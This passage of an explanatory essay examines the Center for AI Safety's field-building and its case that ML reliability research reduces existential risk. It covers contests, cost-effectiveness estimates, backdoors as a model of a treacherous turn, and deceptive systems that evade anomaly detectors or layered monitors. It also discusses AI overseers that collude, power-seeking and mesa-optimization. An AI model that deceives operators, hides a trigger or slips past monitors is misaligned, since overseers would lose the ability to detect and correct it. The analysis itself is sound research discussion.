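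The more than 130 posters were just as mixed. Roughly a third of the titles mention adversaries, attacks or poisoned data. Others concern learned reward functions, a definition of deception, and debate as a way of overseeing models. Two posters applied safety engineering to social harms, one starting from plane crashes. None of the titles mentions existential risk.

The workshop drew submissions from both traditions, but most of the titles would have fitted in a workshop on only one of them.

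### The competitions

CAIS and its collaborators also ran contests, most of them on problems from the 2021 agenda. The fifth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter advertised several of them. *What's Happening in AI Evaluation (Before the End of the Year)* (Schellaert, 2022) noted the launch of another contest, SafeBench, that November.

| Contest | What entrants had to do | Prize money offered | Date |
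|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Prizes at ECCV, a computer-vision conference | Write a paper on threats beyond tiny changes to pixels | Three best-paper awards | 2022 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS | Tell whether a network would suddenly change its behavior under unknown conditions | $50,000 | 2022 |
| Forecasting competition | Build models that predict world events | $625,000, including $100,000 for a warm-up round | Warm-up round until February 2023 |
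| Moral uncertainty competition | Build models that recognize when a moral question is ambiguous | $100,000 | First round until May 2023 |
| SafeBench, first edition | Propose ideas for ML safety benchmarks | Up to $500,000 | Announced in 2022 |
| SafeBench, later edition | Build benchmarks that assess or reduce AI risks | $250,000 | Under way in 2024 |

The ECCV prizes took up the agenda's call for research on visible and unforeseen attacks. The 2021 paper had proposed a contest on detecting trojans, also called backdoors. The forecasting competition, which used questions such as whether North Korea would launch a long-range missile before a given date, served the systemic-safety goal of better institutional decisions. The moral uncertainty competition reflected the hope that a model able to recognize a contested case would proceed cautiously or ask an operator to step in.

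The prize money did not follow the 2021 ranking of problems. Hendrycks and his coauthors had rated backdoors as more important than institutional decisions, yet the forecasting contest offered more than twelve times as much money as the trojan (backdoor) contest. The size of a prize may depend on what a funder wants or how hard the task is, so the sums are a poor guide to what the founders thought most urgent.

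The prize money advertised may also differ from the amount paid. The workshop, the three CAIS competitions in the 2022 issue and the first SafeBench together advertised up to $1,375,000 in prizes. CAIS's own list of past projects includes the trojan competition and the ECCV prizes but omits the forecasting and moral uncertainty contests, which account for more than half of that total.

SafeBench continued in a smaller form, with three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), it had 120 registrations and support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

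Benchmarks suit this kind of recruitment because they can draw in people who never hear the argument behind them. ML researchers like to compete for higher scores, and anyone who improves a score on a well-chosen safety benchmark contributes to safety, whether or not they believe AI could cause a catastrophe. A benchmark's popularity is therefore weak evidence of how many researchers accept the case for existential risk.

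### The National Science Foundation program

The NSF brought public money into the area in 2023 with a grant program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The program offered $20 million in total, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money. Applicants had to explain how they would establish the safety of a whole system, including under conditions its designers had not foreseen. The program excluded projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better performance on ordinary measures.

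This was probably the program's best route into established university departments, since a federal grant carries more standing than a prize from a new nonprofit. But a specialist in aircraft control or medical software could meet the requirements without having any opinion about human extinction. The money made safety research more attractive, but researchers didn't have to accept Open Philanthropy's reasons for co-funding it.

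### Activity after 2023

In 2024 CAIS helped run another NeurIPS workshop, which accepted 34 of 51 submissions, and hosted conference socials that drew more than 200 researchers.

At the end of 2025 its list of active projects still included the online course Intro to ML Safety, the student scholarships, the newsletter and SafeBench. It also offered safety researchers free use of a computing cluster that can train large models. Unlike a prize, which rewards a paper that already exists, the cluster allows experiments that a university group might otherwise be unable to afford. Newer projects on the list were less closely tied to the 2021 agenda. They included a nontechnical textbook and course on AI safety, ethics and society, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing how capable AI systems are.

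As of June 2026, CAIS still recommended the ML Safety Newsletter in its *AI Safety Newsletter*, though this doesn't prove that new issues were being published. In the spring of 2026, CAIS co-hosted a workshop on the technical foundations for verifying AI systems. It was still recruiting and convening researchers, although the burst of contests from 2022 was over.

### Estimates of influence

The influence of these activities is much harder to observe than the number of posters, registrations or dollars, because it is the difference between what researchers went on to do and what they would have done anyway. CAIS tried to estimate it in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) and a companion paper on student programs. Both papers express the benefit of each activity in "quality-adjusted research years", or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work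 by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness.

For each participant the models calculate

QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · k(t) dt,

where *s* converts the person's job into an equivalent number of scientists and *a* is ability. Inside the integral, which runs over 60 years, *h* is time spent on research, *r* the relevance of the topic, *p* productivity, *d* a discount for later work and *k* the chance of still working in AI. Research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay. The benefit of a program is the total with the program minus the total without it.

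In the simplest example, a program spends $100,000 on 100 researchers, and each of them moves 1% of their effort from an irrelevant topic to one as relevant as adversarial robustness. Over 60 years, without discounting, each researcher adds 0.6 QARYs, for a total of 60, or 600 per million dollars.

The published estimates for the real programs use many more assumptions:

| Program | Budget | Estimated QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
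|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student scholarships | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS 2022 workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS 2022 social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Funding an exceptional scientist to study trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

*ML Safety NeurIPS Social* (Krueger, Lummis and Clymer, 2022) advertised the social in the table as a meetup for people working on AI safety or interested in it. The social comes out far ahead partly because it cost little. The Scholars program does badly because the evaluators expected it to change the topics of its students' later research only slightly.

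The result depends heavily on the relevance figures, which came largely from asking practitioners. For the trojan contest, the evaluators assumed that half of the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered were already working on trojans. On a scale where adversarial robustness is 1, they rated trojans at 10 and the other half's topics at 0.1, so average relevance before the contest was 5.05. They then assumed that 2% of these people's research would shift toward trojans, which raised the average to 5.15. The estimated lasting benefit comes from multiplying that rise of 0.1 over many people and years.

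For the workshop estimate, the evaluators similarly assumed a slight change in entrants' research in later years, and thought it plausible that writing an existential-risk appendix would contribute to it. They did not expect entrants to submit more relevant research than they would have produced anyway. Professors made up a large part of the participants, and the model counts each professor as ten scientists.

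Even on these assumptions, the prizes look less valuable than the workshop itself. With $75,000 less in awards, it would still have produced 250 of the 360 QARYs.

One reader of the code was surprised to find an assumption that attendees' research became about 25% more relevant after a single social event. The evaluators acknowledged such weaknesses, writing that switching between two plausible views of which topics matter could change a program's estimated impact by a factor of more than a thousand.

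The figures are close to worthless as measurements of influence, but they are useful evidence of what CAIS believed. On its scale, a year of work on adversarial robustness counts as 1, a year on trojans as 10, and a year on "power aversion" (keeping AI systems from seeking power) as 100. A hypothetical $50,000 prize for power aversion so scores 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the real trojan contest. All three topics belong to ML safety, but CAIS valued work on a central concern of the existential-risk tradition 100 times as highly as work on the most familiar topic in reliability research.

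The evaluators also described a better test, which is to compare participants' research records before and after a program with those of similar people who did not take part. Publications are public, so somebody could still run this test for the 2022 workshop.

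## The case that reliability and existential risk are one problem

The evaluators who estimated the value of CAIS's programs assumed that a year of robustness research reduces existential risk to some degree. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue for this assumption in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They treat an existential catastrophe as the extreme end of a scale that also includes chemical leaks and car crashes, and apply the tools that other industries use to prevent those accidents.

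The argument is that the damage done by a future AI system with a harmful goal would depend partly on the goal, but also on how soon people notice and how easily the system can fool whatever is supposed to restrain it. Reliability researchers already study detection and resistance to being fooled, so on this view they are already working on existential risk. The argument holds even if catastrophe is unlikely. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite estimates of a single-digit percent chance over the next century, and think that is enough to justify preparing.

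### The risk equation

The equation Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability describes the risk from one hazard at a time. Hazard is how severe and how common a source of danger is. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. A chemical company can reduce the risk from leaks by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building its plant far from towns (exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (vulnerability).

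Alignment researchers try to lower the hazard from AI agents with slightly wrong objectives by making such objectives rarer and milder. Better monitoring lowers exposure by letting operators catch such an agent earlier. Robustness research lowers vulnerability by making it harder for the agent to trick the models that score or supervise it. Work on systemic safety can lower all three, for instance by securing the computers that the agent, or somebody stealing it, would have to break into.

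Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation "notional" because the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact. There is no unit for measuring exposure to a deceptive machine, and halving vulnerability may not halve the risk. The factors can also affect one another. For example, a driver wearing a seatbelt may feel safe enough to speed.

A longer version of the equation divides the product by people's ability to cope with an accident or recover from it. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, that ability might be zero, and *X-Risk Analysis* concludes that the risk is "limitlessly great". Taken literally, the equation would make every existential risk infinite, however unlikely, and no safety work could lower it. It is more useful as a checklist of places to intervene.

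As a checklist, it supports the modest claim that several kinds of research *can* bear on the same hazard, but it doesn't show that any particular piece of research does. For example, a better-calibrated rain forecast doesn't lower any factor in the risk from a deceptive agent. So the founders also need to show specific links between reliability problems and existential hazards.

### Nines of reliability

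Engineers often count reliability in nines. If a system succeeds with probability *p*, its number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p).

A success rate of 90% has one nine, 99% has two and 99.99% has four. Most technologies reach a point where they are reliable enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risk has no such point, because a single failure is permanent, and that adding nines therefore stays valuable.

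To show how valuable this is, they suppose that existential catastrophes follow a Poisson process, which means the chance of one is the same every year, whatever happened earlier. If the rate is λ per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−λt) and the average wait for a catastrophe is 1/λ years.

If the rate of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 per year, the average wait is 1,000 years and the chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 9.5%. Adding one nine of reliability cuts the rate to 1 in 10,000, which lengthens the wait to 10,000 years and lowers the chance per century to about 1%. Another nine makes the wait 100,000 years. The first nine adds 9,000 expected years and the second adds 90,000, which is why Hendrycks and Mazeika say the returns do not diminish steeply.

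They admit that the supposition is simplistic, and a lot depends on it. Suppose instead that the danger is concentrated in the period when AI systems first overtake people, and that humanity is safe if it gets through. With a 10% chance of failure in that period, one more nine raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99%. The next nine raises it only to 99.9%. Each further nine is still worth having, but it adds only a tenth as much as the one before.

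The nines also have to measure the right kind of success. The cleaning robot that mops over a live socket could finish its rounds on schedule 99.99% of the time, which is four nines, and still regularly start fires.

Commenting on the 2021 paper for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research, Hendrycks replied that "it's hard to be safe without high reliability". He did not expect systems to become reliable automatically, even if they outperformed people in important respects. He pointed out that researchers had long ago solved the standard test of reading handwritten digits, but still had no digit classifier that was reliable on unusual inputs.

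He also took the agenda's idea of competent errors further, describing how a reliability failure could become a wrong goal. An agent that meets an event unlike anything in its training might keep acting competently but start "heavily optimizing the wrong thing". If the agent is powerful enough, this is the danger that researchers in the existential-risk tradition worry about, and it began as a failure to handle a rare event. Of all the founders' arguments, this one comes closest to making the two problems the same, but it does not cover an agent that had the wrong goal from the beginning and handles rare events well.

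### Layers of protection

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrated the 2021 agenda with the Swiss cheese model used in accident research. Each safety measure is a slice with holes, and a hazard causes harm only if it passes through a hole in every slice.

Suppose there are four layers, one for each area of the agenda, and each misses 10% of hazards. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all four is

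0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or 0.01%. Four mediocre defenses with one nine each together give four nines. This is the attraction of the model for someone who wants to unite the two traditions. No layer has to be nearly perfect, and a layer built by reliability researchers counts for as much as one built by alignment researchers.

Independence matters enormously here, though. Suppose 1% of hazards exploit a weakness that all four layers share. All of those get through, along with 0.01% of the rest, so the total is

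0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101,

or about 1%. That is a hundred times worse, and two of the four nines are gone. A fifth layer with the same weakness would leave the total at about 1%.

Hendrycks and colleagues call their picture "highly simplified" and attach no numbers to it. There was already reason to expect shared weaknesses in machine learning. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues had found that one altered image could fool two networks trained on different data. A monitor and a reward model that are both neural networks may therefore fail on the same input. An AI system that could tell when people were watching it might get past several layers at once. Layers help most against accidents that nobody is steering, and least against a capable opponent looking for the hole they have in common, which is the case that existential-risk researchers fear most. (Safety engineers have their own doubts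 about how the program borrowed such tools.)

The 2021 paper closes by arguing that safety requires all four areas. A system with bad goals may be dangerous by itself. One with good goals may still go wrong in a rare event, fall to an attacker who has broken into its software, or serve a malicious user whom nobody is monitoring. This argument is plausible, and it shows that the areas are complementary, but not that progress in one is progress in another.

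### Adversarial robustness and proxy gaming

The most technical link between the two problems starts from the 2016 list's point that an agent maximizing a learned reward is in the position of an attacker. *X-Risk Analysis* extends this to a future in which one AI system encodes a stand-in for human values and another tries to score well on it. If the first system's errors become hard enough to find, the easiest way to score well is to do what people want.

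A toy example shows how robust a reward network must be when an agent optimizes against it. The network correctly gives a good plan a score of 8. There are also a million bad plans, and the network wrongly scores one in every 100,000 of them above 8, so ten bad plans beat the good one. An agent that searches all the plans for the highest score will choose one of those ten. Making the network ten times more robust would still leave one such plan, and the agent would choose it. The agent will choose the good plan only when the network is robust enough that the agent can't find any bad plan scored above 8.

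By 2022 researchers had solid evidence that neural networks were easy to fool and that agents exploited bad objectives, as the agent in the boat-racing game had. But the boat's reward was the game's own score rather than a neural network, so more adversarial training would not have helped. The claim connecting the two findings, that research on altered images would make learned objectives safer to optimize, was an argument by analogy.

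In the fifth *Pragmatic AI Safety* essay, Hendrycks and Woodside listed criticisms of each research problem, without endorsing all of them. The criticisms of adversarial robustness research were that progress was slow, that little of what researchers learned about adversarial images seemed to carry over to text, and that a robust overseer would be no obstacle if two intelligent systems colluded.

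Even so, they raised their rating of adversarial robustness's importance from 2 out of 3 in the 2021 paper to 3 in the 2022 works.

### Anomaly detection and deceptive systems

Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that future anomaly detectors will act as a "watchdog" for AI systems, giving early warning when a system has acquired a new goal, is gaming its objective, or is deceiving its operators.

The evidence in 2022 came from more ordinary anomalies. In 2019, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich had found that training various detectors on a diverse set of real outliers made them much better at detecting kinds of outlier not included in their training, across several datasets. This was an advance on the reliability problem, and it suggests that detecting the unfamiliar is partly a general ability.

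Unlike an unfamiliar photograph, a deceptive system tries to look normal. If a model has misled its overseers since early in training, a detector that learned from its deceptive answers will treat them as normal and won't flag them. Hendrycks and Woodside note that researchers paid little attention to anomalies that an adversary disguises. They also report the criticism that detecting a rogue system is useless once it can't be stopped. *X-Risk Analysis* is rightly cautious, claiming only that anomaly detection could "possibly" help detect deception in the future.

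Some of the proposed benefits concern hazards other than misbehaving AI. Detectors might scan hospital samples for engineered pathogens or flag suspicious shipments of weapon components. Reliability research would bear more directly on existential risk in these cases, since the detector only has to detect the threat. But these cases do little to connect reliability research with the problem of AI systems that have the wrong goals.

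### Backdoors and sudden changes of behavior

Writers on existential risk have long worried about a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops once people can no longer correct it. A backdoored network similarly misbehaves only when its trigger appears, and Hendrycks and Mazeika call backdoors a "microcosm" of the treacherous turn.

This link had the best evidence of the three. Researchers had repeatedly shown that a network can pass ordinary tests while hiding a harmful function, and they had made some progress at detecting such functions. *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper, introduced a method that searched for inputs that could act as triggers. It could often tell a backdoored network from a clean one using only a small set of clean examples. The triggers it recovered did not look like the originals, but they were close enough in effect to help remove the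 backdoor.

Despite the resemblance, these backdoors differ from a treacherous turn. People planted them, and most only changed which label a classifier gave. Hendrycks and Woodside concede that a real treacherous turn may be more complex and hidden quite differently. Its trigger would presumably be a judgment about the world, something like "nobody can stop me now", rather than a pattern in the corner of an image. *X-Risk Analysis* claims only "at least some chance" of transfer.

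Hendrycks and Mazeika defend such simplified problems. They argue that nearly all progress in machine learning comes from concrete goals that researchers can measure, and that a problem with every feature of a future catastrophe would be too hard to study with present methods. With a simpler problem, they say, researchers can discard bad ideas quickly and build on good ones. This is a strong argument for studying some simplified problem, but how much researchers learn from a particular one depends on whether it keeps the feature that makes the full problem hard. For deception, that feature may be the system's own effort to avoid detection.

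### Eight hazards and the research meant to reduce them

*X-Risk Analysis* also goes through eight "speculative hazards" and names research that could make each less likely.

| Hazard | Research meant to reduce it |
|---|---|
| Weaponization | Cyberdefense, better institutional decisions, cooperative AI, anomaly detection |
| Enfeeblement, as people hand their work and skills over to machines | Value clarification, moral decision-making, power aversion |
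| Eroded epistemics, as persuasive AI and misinformation damage people's judgment | Honest AI, better institutional decisions |
| Proxy misspecification | Adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, moral decision-making, value clarification |
| Value lock-in, as one group's values become permanent | Moral decision-making, value clarification, calibrated uncertainty, cooperative AI |
| Emergent functionality | Anomaly detection, transparency |
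| Deception | Honest AI, anomaly detection, backdoor research, cooperative AI |
| Power-seeking | Power aversion, cooperative AI |

Anomaly detection is listed as relevant to four of the founders' eight existential hazards, so they had some reason to call it indispensable. Adversarial robustness and calibration are listed for one each. None of these classic reliability topics is listed for power-seeking, which is central to the older argument about existential risk. For that hazard, the founders place their hope in power aversion, a topic that by their account only a handful of people were working on in 2022.

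Hendrycks and Mazeika would object to counting only direct links like these. Drawing on systems theory, they argue that research can also make accidents less likely indirectly, for example by making safety features cheaper or improving a field's safety culture. That may well be true, but indirect benefits are harder to check.

### The X-Risk Sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the X-Risk Sheet, a 15-item questionnaire, to make authors spell out such links. Authors explain how their work is supposed to reduce existential risk, which failures it affects directly, and which contributing factors it affects indirectly. They also describe a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life.

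Several items are checkboxes, and ticking one generally counts against the work. Authors must say whether their findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, whether their method depends on reliable human behavior, and whether it reduces performance so much that competitors would be tempted to drop it. Six items deal with the balance between safety and capabilities.

The paper includes five completed examples. The one for a well-known adversarial training method is fairly candid. It ticks the box for competitive pressure, because the method made image classifiers less accurate and more expensive to train, and most real applications did not use it. It also acknowledges that limits on pixel changes may be irrelevant to the robustness of objectives.

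Another sheet covers *Jiminy Cricket*, a set of 25 text adventure games in which researchers labeled actions as right or wrong. The sheet includes the objection that the games are a poor test for existential risk because they offer agents few chances to seek power, and the reply that agents that cannot yet avoid blatantly wrong actions have to learn that first. The anomaly detection sheet mentions that better detectors could help a totalitarian government entrench itself.

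The sheet on power-seeking has the firmest but narrowest support of the five. It describes a mathematical proof that optimal agents tend to seek power in a large class of simplified decision problems. The proof does not rely on experiments, but it covers only optimal agents, which trained networks are not.

These sheets lay out an author's reasoning so that a reader can find the weak step, but they don't test that reasoning. Hendrycks and Mazeika chose all five examples as papers that reduce existential risk, and that is the conclusion of every sheet. A sheet for a solid reliability paper with no bearing on catastrophe would have been more informative, because it would have shown whether the questions can be used to distinguish such a paper from one that reduces existential risk.

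### Casper's argument from near-term applications

Stephen Casper, an AI researcher who works on interpretability, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had written that alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper accepted Christiano's main point but gave three reasons for resisting the idea that work on existential safety has little to do with present uses of AI.

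One argument for treating reliability and existential risk together is that harms short of extinction matter in themselves. Another is that people who work on present harms could be allies of existential-safety researchers, who had put some of them off by seeming dismissive. Both arguments may be right, but neither shows that the technical problems overlap.

Casper's remaining reason is that he finds it hard to imagine near-term AI going very well without producing tools that people could reuse when the stakes are higher. Making self-driving cars safe would require better robustness and anomaly detection. Making recommender systems good for their users would require ways to distinguish what people truly want from what they seem to want. He also gives legal examples: rules against discriminatory systems or AI weapons would set precedents, and the resulting bureaucracy might slow the release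 of dangerous systems later. Like the founders in 2022, Casper argues that such work would carry over but gives no case in which it had.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, agreed with most of this but objected to the emphasis on harms short of extinction. He thought the claim was true as stated but could mislead. He argued that near-term problems should meet the same tests of importance, tractability and neglectedness as any other cause, and that they are harder to judge because many are prominent and politically charged. He found the case strongest for widely used products that companies have little incentive to fix, such as recommender systems. Casper replied that he did not disagree in substance, and that this reason alone would not make near-term work a top priority.

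Another reader offered a counterexample to the technical claim. A tool that detects whether a model is saying what it believes would do little for a self-driving car, because the car lacks the ability to drive safely enough rather than hiding it. Casper answered that the lie-detection research used a general technique for reading a network's internal states, which people could apply to other problems. The reader granted that general improvements to the technique might help with cars, but saw less use for improvements specific to lie detection.

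## The Pragmatic AI Safety essays and complex systems

Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that research can lower existential risk indirectly, for instance by improving a field's safety culture. Thomas Woodside and Hendrycks argued this more fully in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, which they posted in 2022 on forums that alignment researchers read. Woodside was then a Yale undergraduate on leave to work with Hendrycks.

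Pragmatic AI Safety was planned as a series of six essays, but its index lists only five. These introduce the approach, describe the ML field, explain complex systems, discuss how to choose research, and go through open problems. The sixth was to give advice on doing research well.

### What the essays asked of alignment researchers

Woodside and Hendrycks thought safety research was falling behind machine learning. In 2012, researchers trained AlexNet, a breakthrough image classifier, on two graphics chips. By 2022, companies were using thousands of chips for a single model.

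According to the Pragmatic AI Safety essays, part of the trouble was that many safety researchers worked on mathematical theories of hypothetical future systems. These theorists had made little progress, were still unsure which problems to work on, and could not make good use of many newcomers. Safety teams in industry studied real neural networks and could test ideas quickly, but their work often also made models more capable. If hundreds more people joined them, they might hasten the danger they wanted to prevent. Neither group paid enough attention to social factors such as incentives and competition.

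Their alternative has three pillars: safety researchers should adopt the working habits of the ML community, avoid making models more capable in the name of safety, and consider the people and institutions around an AI system as well as the system itself. Woodside and Hendrycks offered this as a complement to existing approaches, including theoretical work.

The argument for the first pillar is based on the ML community's record. The community had learned to colorize photographs, predict how proteins fold and beat people at poker, mostly by breaking distant goals into small problems with a score that anyone could try to improve. In the second essay, *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field* (2022), Woodside and Hendrycks argue for measurable goals, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika do in *X-Risk Analysis*, and want safety researchers to supply them. They also recommend problems at the "edge of chaos",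 between areas too confused for progress and areas where the easy work is finished. One of their examples is inventing a good metric for a confused area.

This record comes from problems where success is easy to recognize, such as poker, where consistent winning shows that a program plays well. Nobody has an equally simple check for whether a model would deceive its operators if it had the chance.

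One reader complained that the approach reduced AI safety to finding good metrics and neglected theory that might reveal risks no benchmark measures. The reply, presumably Woodside's because it included a note that Hendrycks had not reviewed it, was that mathematical proofs had done little to make deep learning work and so were unlikely to make it safe. The reader answered that theorists had predicted some failures before they appeared in real systems. The history of adversarial examples partly supports both sides, since experiments revealed the effect and a theory of it then led to a new attack.

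Woodside and Hendrycks also asked alignment researchers to rely less on "asymptotic reasoning", meaning arguments that push some quantity to its limit. One such argument is that a defense is worthless because an infinitely capable adversary would get past it. They replied that defenders will have better systems too, so the important factors are the gap between attack and defense and how fast each side improves. They also noted that companies find loopholes in the precise rules of a tax code, but a murderer can seldom escape through a loophole in the definition of homicide, because a judge and jury interpret words such as "intent". A neural network might learn to apply similarly loose standards to the conduct of another AI system.

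They acknowledge the limits of this argument. Such standards restrain a system only if it is not too much more intelligent than its judges, and AI systems can hold one another in check only if they do not collude. Woodside and Hendrycks therefore thought it extremely important to prevent any one system from becoming vastly more capable than all the others. A reader who expects exactly that to happen will feel that the two have assumed away the hardest part of the problem. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a review of the related online course, describes its writer's earlier view from outside the field. He had associated AI safety with the sudden arrival of a superintelligence, so a pragmatic effort to reduce misalignment gradually had not seemed very useful to him.

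### Why accidents seldom have one cause

A complex system has many parts whose interactions produce behavior that no part shows alone. Ant colonies, power grids and financial markets are examples. Someone who studied a single ant would not learn how the colony finds food. Many statistical methods can also fail on complex systems because they assume that the parts act independently.

Older methods of accident analysis traced a chain of events back to a root cause. Woodside and Hendrycks write that many industries have moved away from this, because accidents in complex systems usually require several conditions at once. Suppose a company releases a dangerous model. A filter misses a harmful request, and operators ignore a monitor's alarm because the monitor has been giving false alarms all month. Longer tests would have revealed both faults, but managers cut testing short to beat a competitor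 to market. Fixing any one of these conditions might have prevented the accident, so it makes little sense to call one of them *the* cause.

Woodside and Hendrycks conclude that alignment researchers take too narrow a view when they ask how a project *directly* reduces existential risk. The question favors projects with a short, simple path to a result and excludes diffuse factors, which make many different accidents a little more or less likely. Smoking is one of their examples. Some smokers never get cancer, but not smoking is still a good way to avoid it. Similarly, rising wealth reduces child mortality, although nobody can say which children it saved.

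A diffuse factor such as safety culture could matter more than a direct technical fix. Suppose ten kinds of accident each have a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe. A technical fix that halves the chance for one kind lowers the total risk by about 1 percentage point. A better safety culture that makes every kind a tenth less likely lowers it by about 2 points. But if the better culture makes each kind only a thousandth less likely, the total risk falls by about 0.02 points. Nobody knows which estimate of the effect of culture is closer to the truth.

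Epidemiologists could measure the harm from smoking by comparing large numbers of smokers and nonsmokers. Woodside and Hendrycks admit that nobody can do this for existential catastrophes, because no one could observe more than one. They suggest relying instead on factors that have proved useful in similar settings, and they compiled a list from Charles Perrow, Nancy Leveson and other writers on high-risk technologies. The list includes competition, alarm fatigue, the size of safety teams and the cost of safety measures. Leveson, who has advised many industries on designing such technologies, considers safety culture the most important factor to fix.

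The evidence for these factors therefore comes from industries where accidents recur and investigators can learn from each one. That is a sensible place to start, but a grantmaker can't use it to work out which ML projects improve the safety culture of AI research. Woodside and Hendrycks accept that some research presented as relevant to existential risk has no bearing on it, and they worry that indirectly useful research could drift from its purpose. But researchers can also claim that an irrelevant project helps indirectly, and the complex-systems argument provides no way to identify false claims of this kind. If researchers had to explain a project's direct effects, they would at least have to name some of the steps by which it would reduce risk.

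### Neural networks, organizations and the research field

Woodside and Hendrycks describe neural networks as complex systems because a trained network spreads its concepts over many weak connections, and training organizes those connections without an engineer deciding what each one does. They draw their lessons about such systems mostly from John Gall's *The Systems Bible* (1975), a half-joking book of laws about how systems fail.

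One of Gall's laws is that a large system made by enlarging a small one does not behave like the small one. Woodside and Hendrycks infer that developers should not count on a bigger version of a well-behaved model to behave well. Another law is that every complex system that works evolved from a simple system that worked. From this they infer that making present models safe should be a top priority. These lessons are in tension, since the first is a reason to doubt that safety in present models will carry over to larger ones. Their compromise is to start with simple systems and enlarge them carefully. This is reasonable advice, but it leaves open how much can be learned about a large model from a safe small one, which is what a reliability researcher hoping to reduce existential risk most needs to know.

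Gall also held that the parts of a system put their own goals first. For example, a government department created to carry out a policy may end up trying to expand its own power. The counterpart in machine learning is "mesa-optimization", in which a trained network pursues a goal that differs from the one its training rewarded. Woodside and Hendrycks say systems theorists had predicted this in more general terms for decades, and they take it as evidence that systems theory can predict failures as well as explain them.

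The prediction is too general, though, to help a researcher work out when a network will acquire such a goal or how to detect it. Hendrycks and Woodside also left the problem out of their main list of research areas in the fifth essay. They wanted to study it in groups of agents that delegate subgoals to one another, and thought the agents of 2022 were not capable enough for this.

An AI company is a complex system too. A sound safety method may fail there because managers have a deadline, or because employees expect retaliation for reporting problems. Woodside and Hendrycks recommend habits that counteract these pressures, such as worrying about failures that have not happened yet and letting information travel outside the official reporting lines.

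Woodside and Hendrycks treat the research field in the same way. They expected experiments on the most advanced systems to become so expensive that very few people would choose the direction of that work. They thought that most top AI researchers in 2022 had no sympathy for safety and that money would not change this. They pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three pioneers of deep learning, all still held academic posts, although technology companies would surely have paid more for all of their time. Such people work on what interests them, so Woodside and Hendrycks wanted to offer them interesting, well-defined safety problems and the money to pursue them. Their proposed methods included workshops and prizes, and CAIS organized both.

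The essays' remarks on safety culture suggest another way reliability research could reduce existential risk. The essays argue that people who build highly reliable systems learn to think about rare, severe failures in a way that people who only improve average accuracy do not. An engineer might spend ten years on self-driving cars without developing any method that works on a deceptive agent, but still bring to her next job the habit of asking what could go badly wrong. If this argument is right, reliability research could help through the people it trains, even if its technical methods do not transfer.

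Woodside and Hendrycks give no evidence that this happens, but it is easier to study than most of their claims. Somebody could ask whether robustness researchers who later joined AI companies were more likely than their colleagues to delay a release or report a fault.

### The argument for diversifying research

If many factors affect safety and nobody knows which matter most, it seems unwise to focus on only one. Woodside and Hendrycks compare the field to an investor. One person can reasonably specialize in the approach with the highest expected value, but if the whole field does so and the approach fails, the field has no alternative ready. They add that diversification lets researchers proceed without first settling how soon or how suddenly advanced AI will arrive. In the fifth essay, they therefore decline to argue that any one research area matters most.

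The essays cite early AI safety as an example of a badly diversified field, which they say had spent a very large fraction of its resources on reinforcement learning while the larger ML community concentrated on other kinds of deep learning that turned out to be at least as promising. Reinforcement learning has since regained importance as a standard part of training large language models. If anything, this makes the case for diversifying stronger than it was in 2022.

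Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who also answered Casper, thought the comparison with finance was mistaken. Investors diversify to reduce variance, meaning how widely the possible results spread around their average, and they accept a lower average return in exchange. Nanda argued that safety researchers probably should not care about variance, because their goal is to make an existential catastrophe as unlikely as possible. Suppose one program is certain to lower the risk by 1 percentage point, and another has an even chance of lowering it by 4 points or not at all. The second is better because it lowers the risk by 2 points on average.

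Nanda is right about this, because risk reduction is already measured in probability, and an extra percentage point of survival probability is worth the same whether it comes from a gamble or a sure thing. But his objection removes only one reason to diversify. He added that the choice depends on what each person is good at and on how much each additional researcher adds to a field.

Suppose 100 researchers can work in area A or area B, and *n* researchers lower the risk by 0.4√*n* percentage points in A or by 0.3√*n* points in B. Any given number of researchers lowers the risk more in A than in B. Because of the square roots, each new researcher adds less than the one before, as when the first few people in a field solve its easiest problems.

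| Division of 100 researchers | Diminishing returns: 0.4√*n* in A, 0.3√*n* in B | Increasing returns: 0.0004*n*² in A, 0.0003*n*² in B |
|---|---|---|
| All in A | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 64 in A, 36 in B | 3.2 + 1.8 = 5.0 points | 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0 points |
| All in B | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |

With diminishing returns, the best split is 64 researchers in A and 36 in B. It lowers the risk by 5 points, compared with 4 if everyone works in the better area, and the calculation doesn't involve variance.

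With increasing returns, each new researcher adds more than the one before. The same division then achieves half as much as putting everyone in A. Returns could increase if researchers need colleagues to check their ideas, or if a safety method is useless until it is complete.

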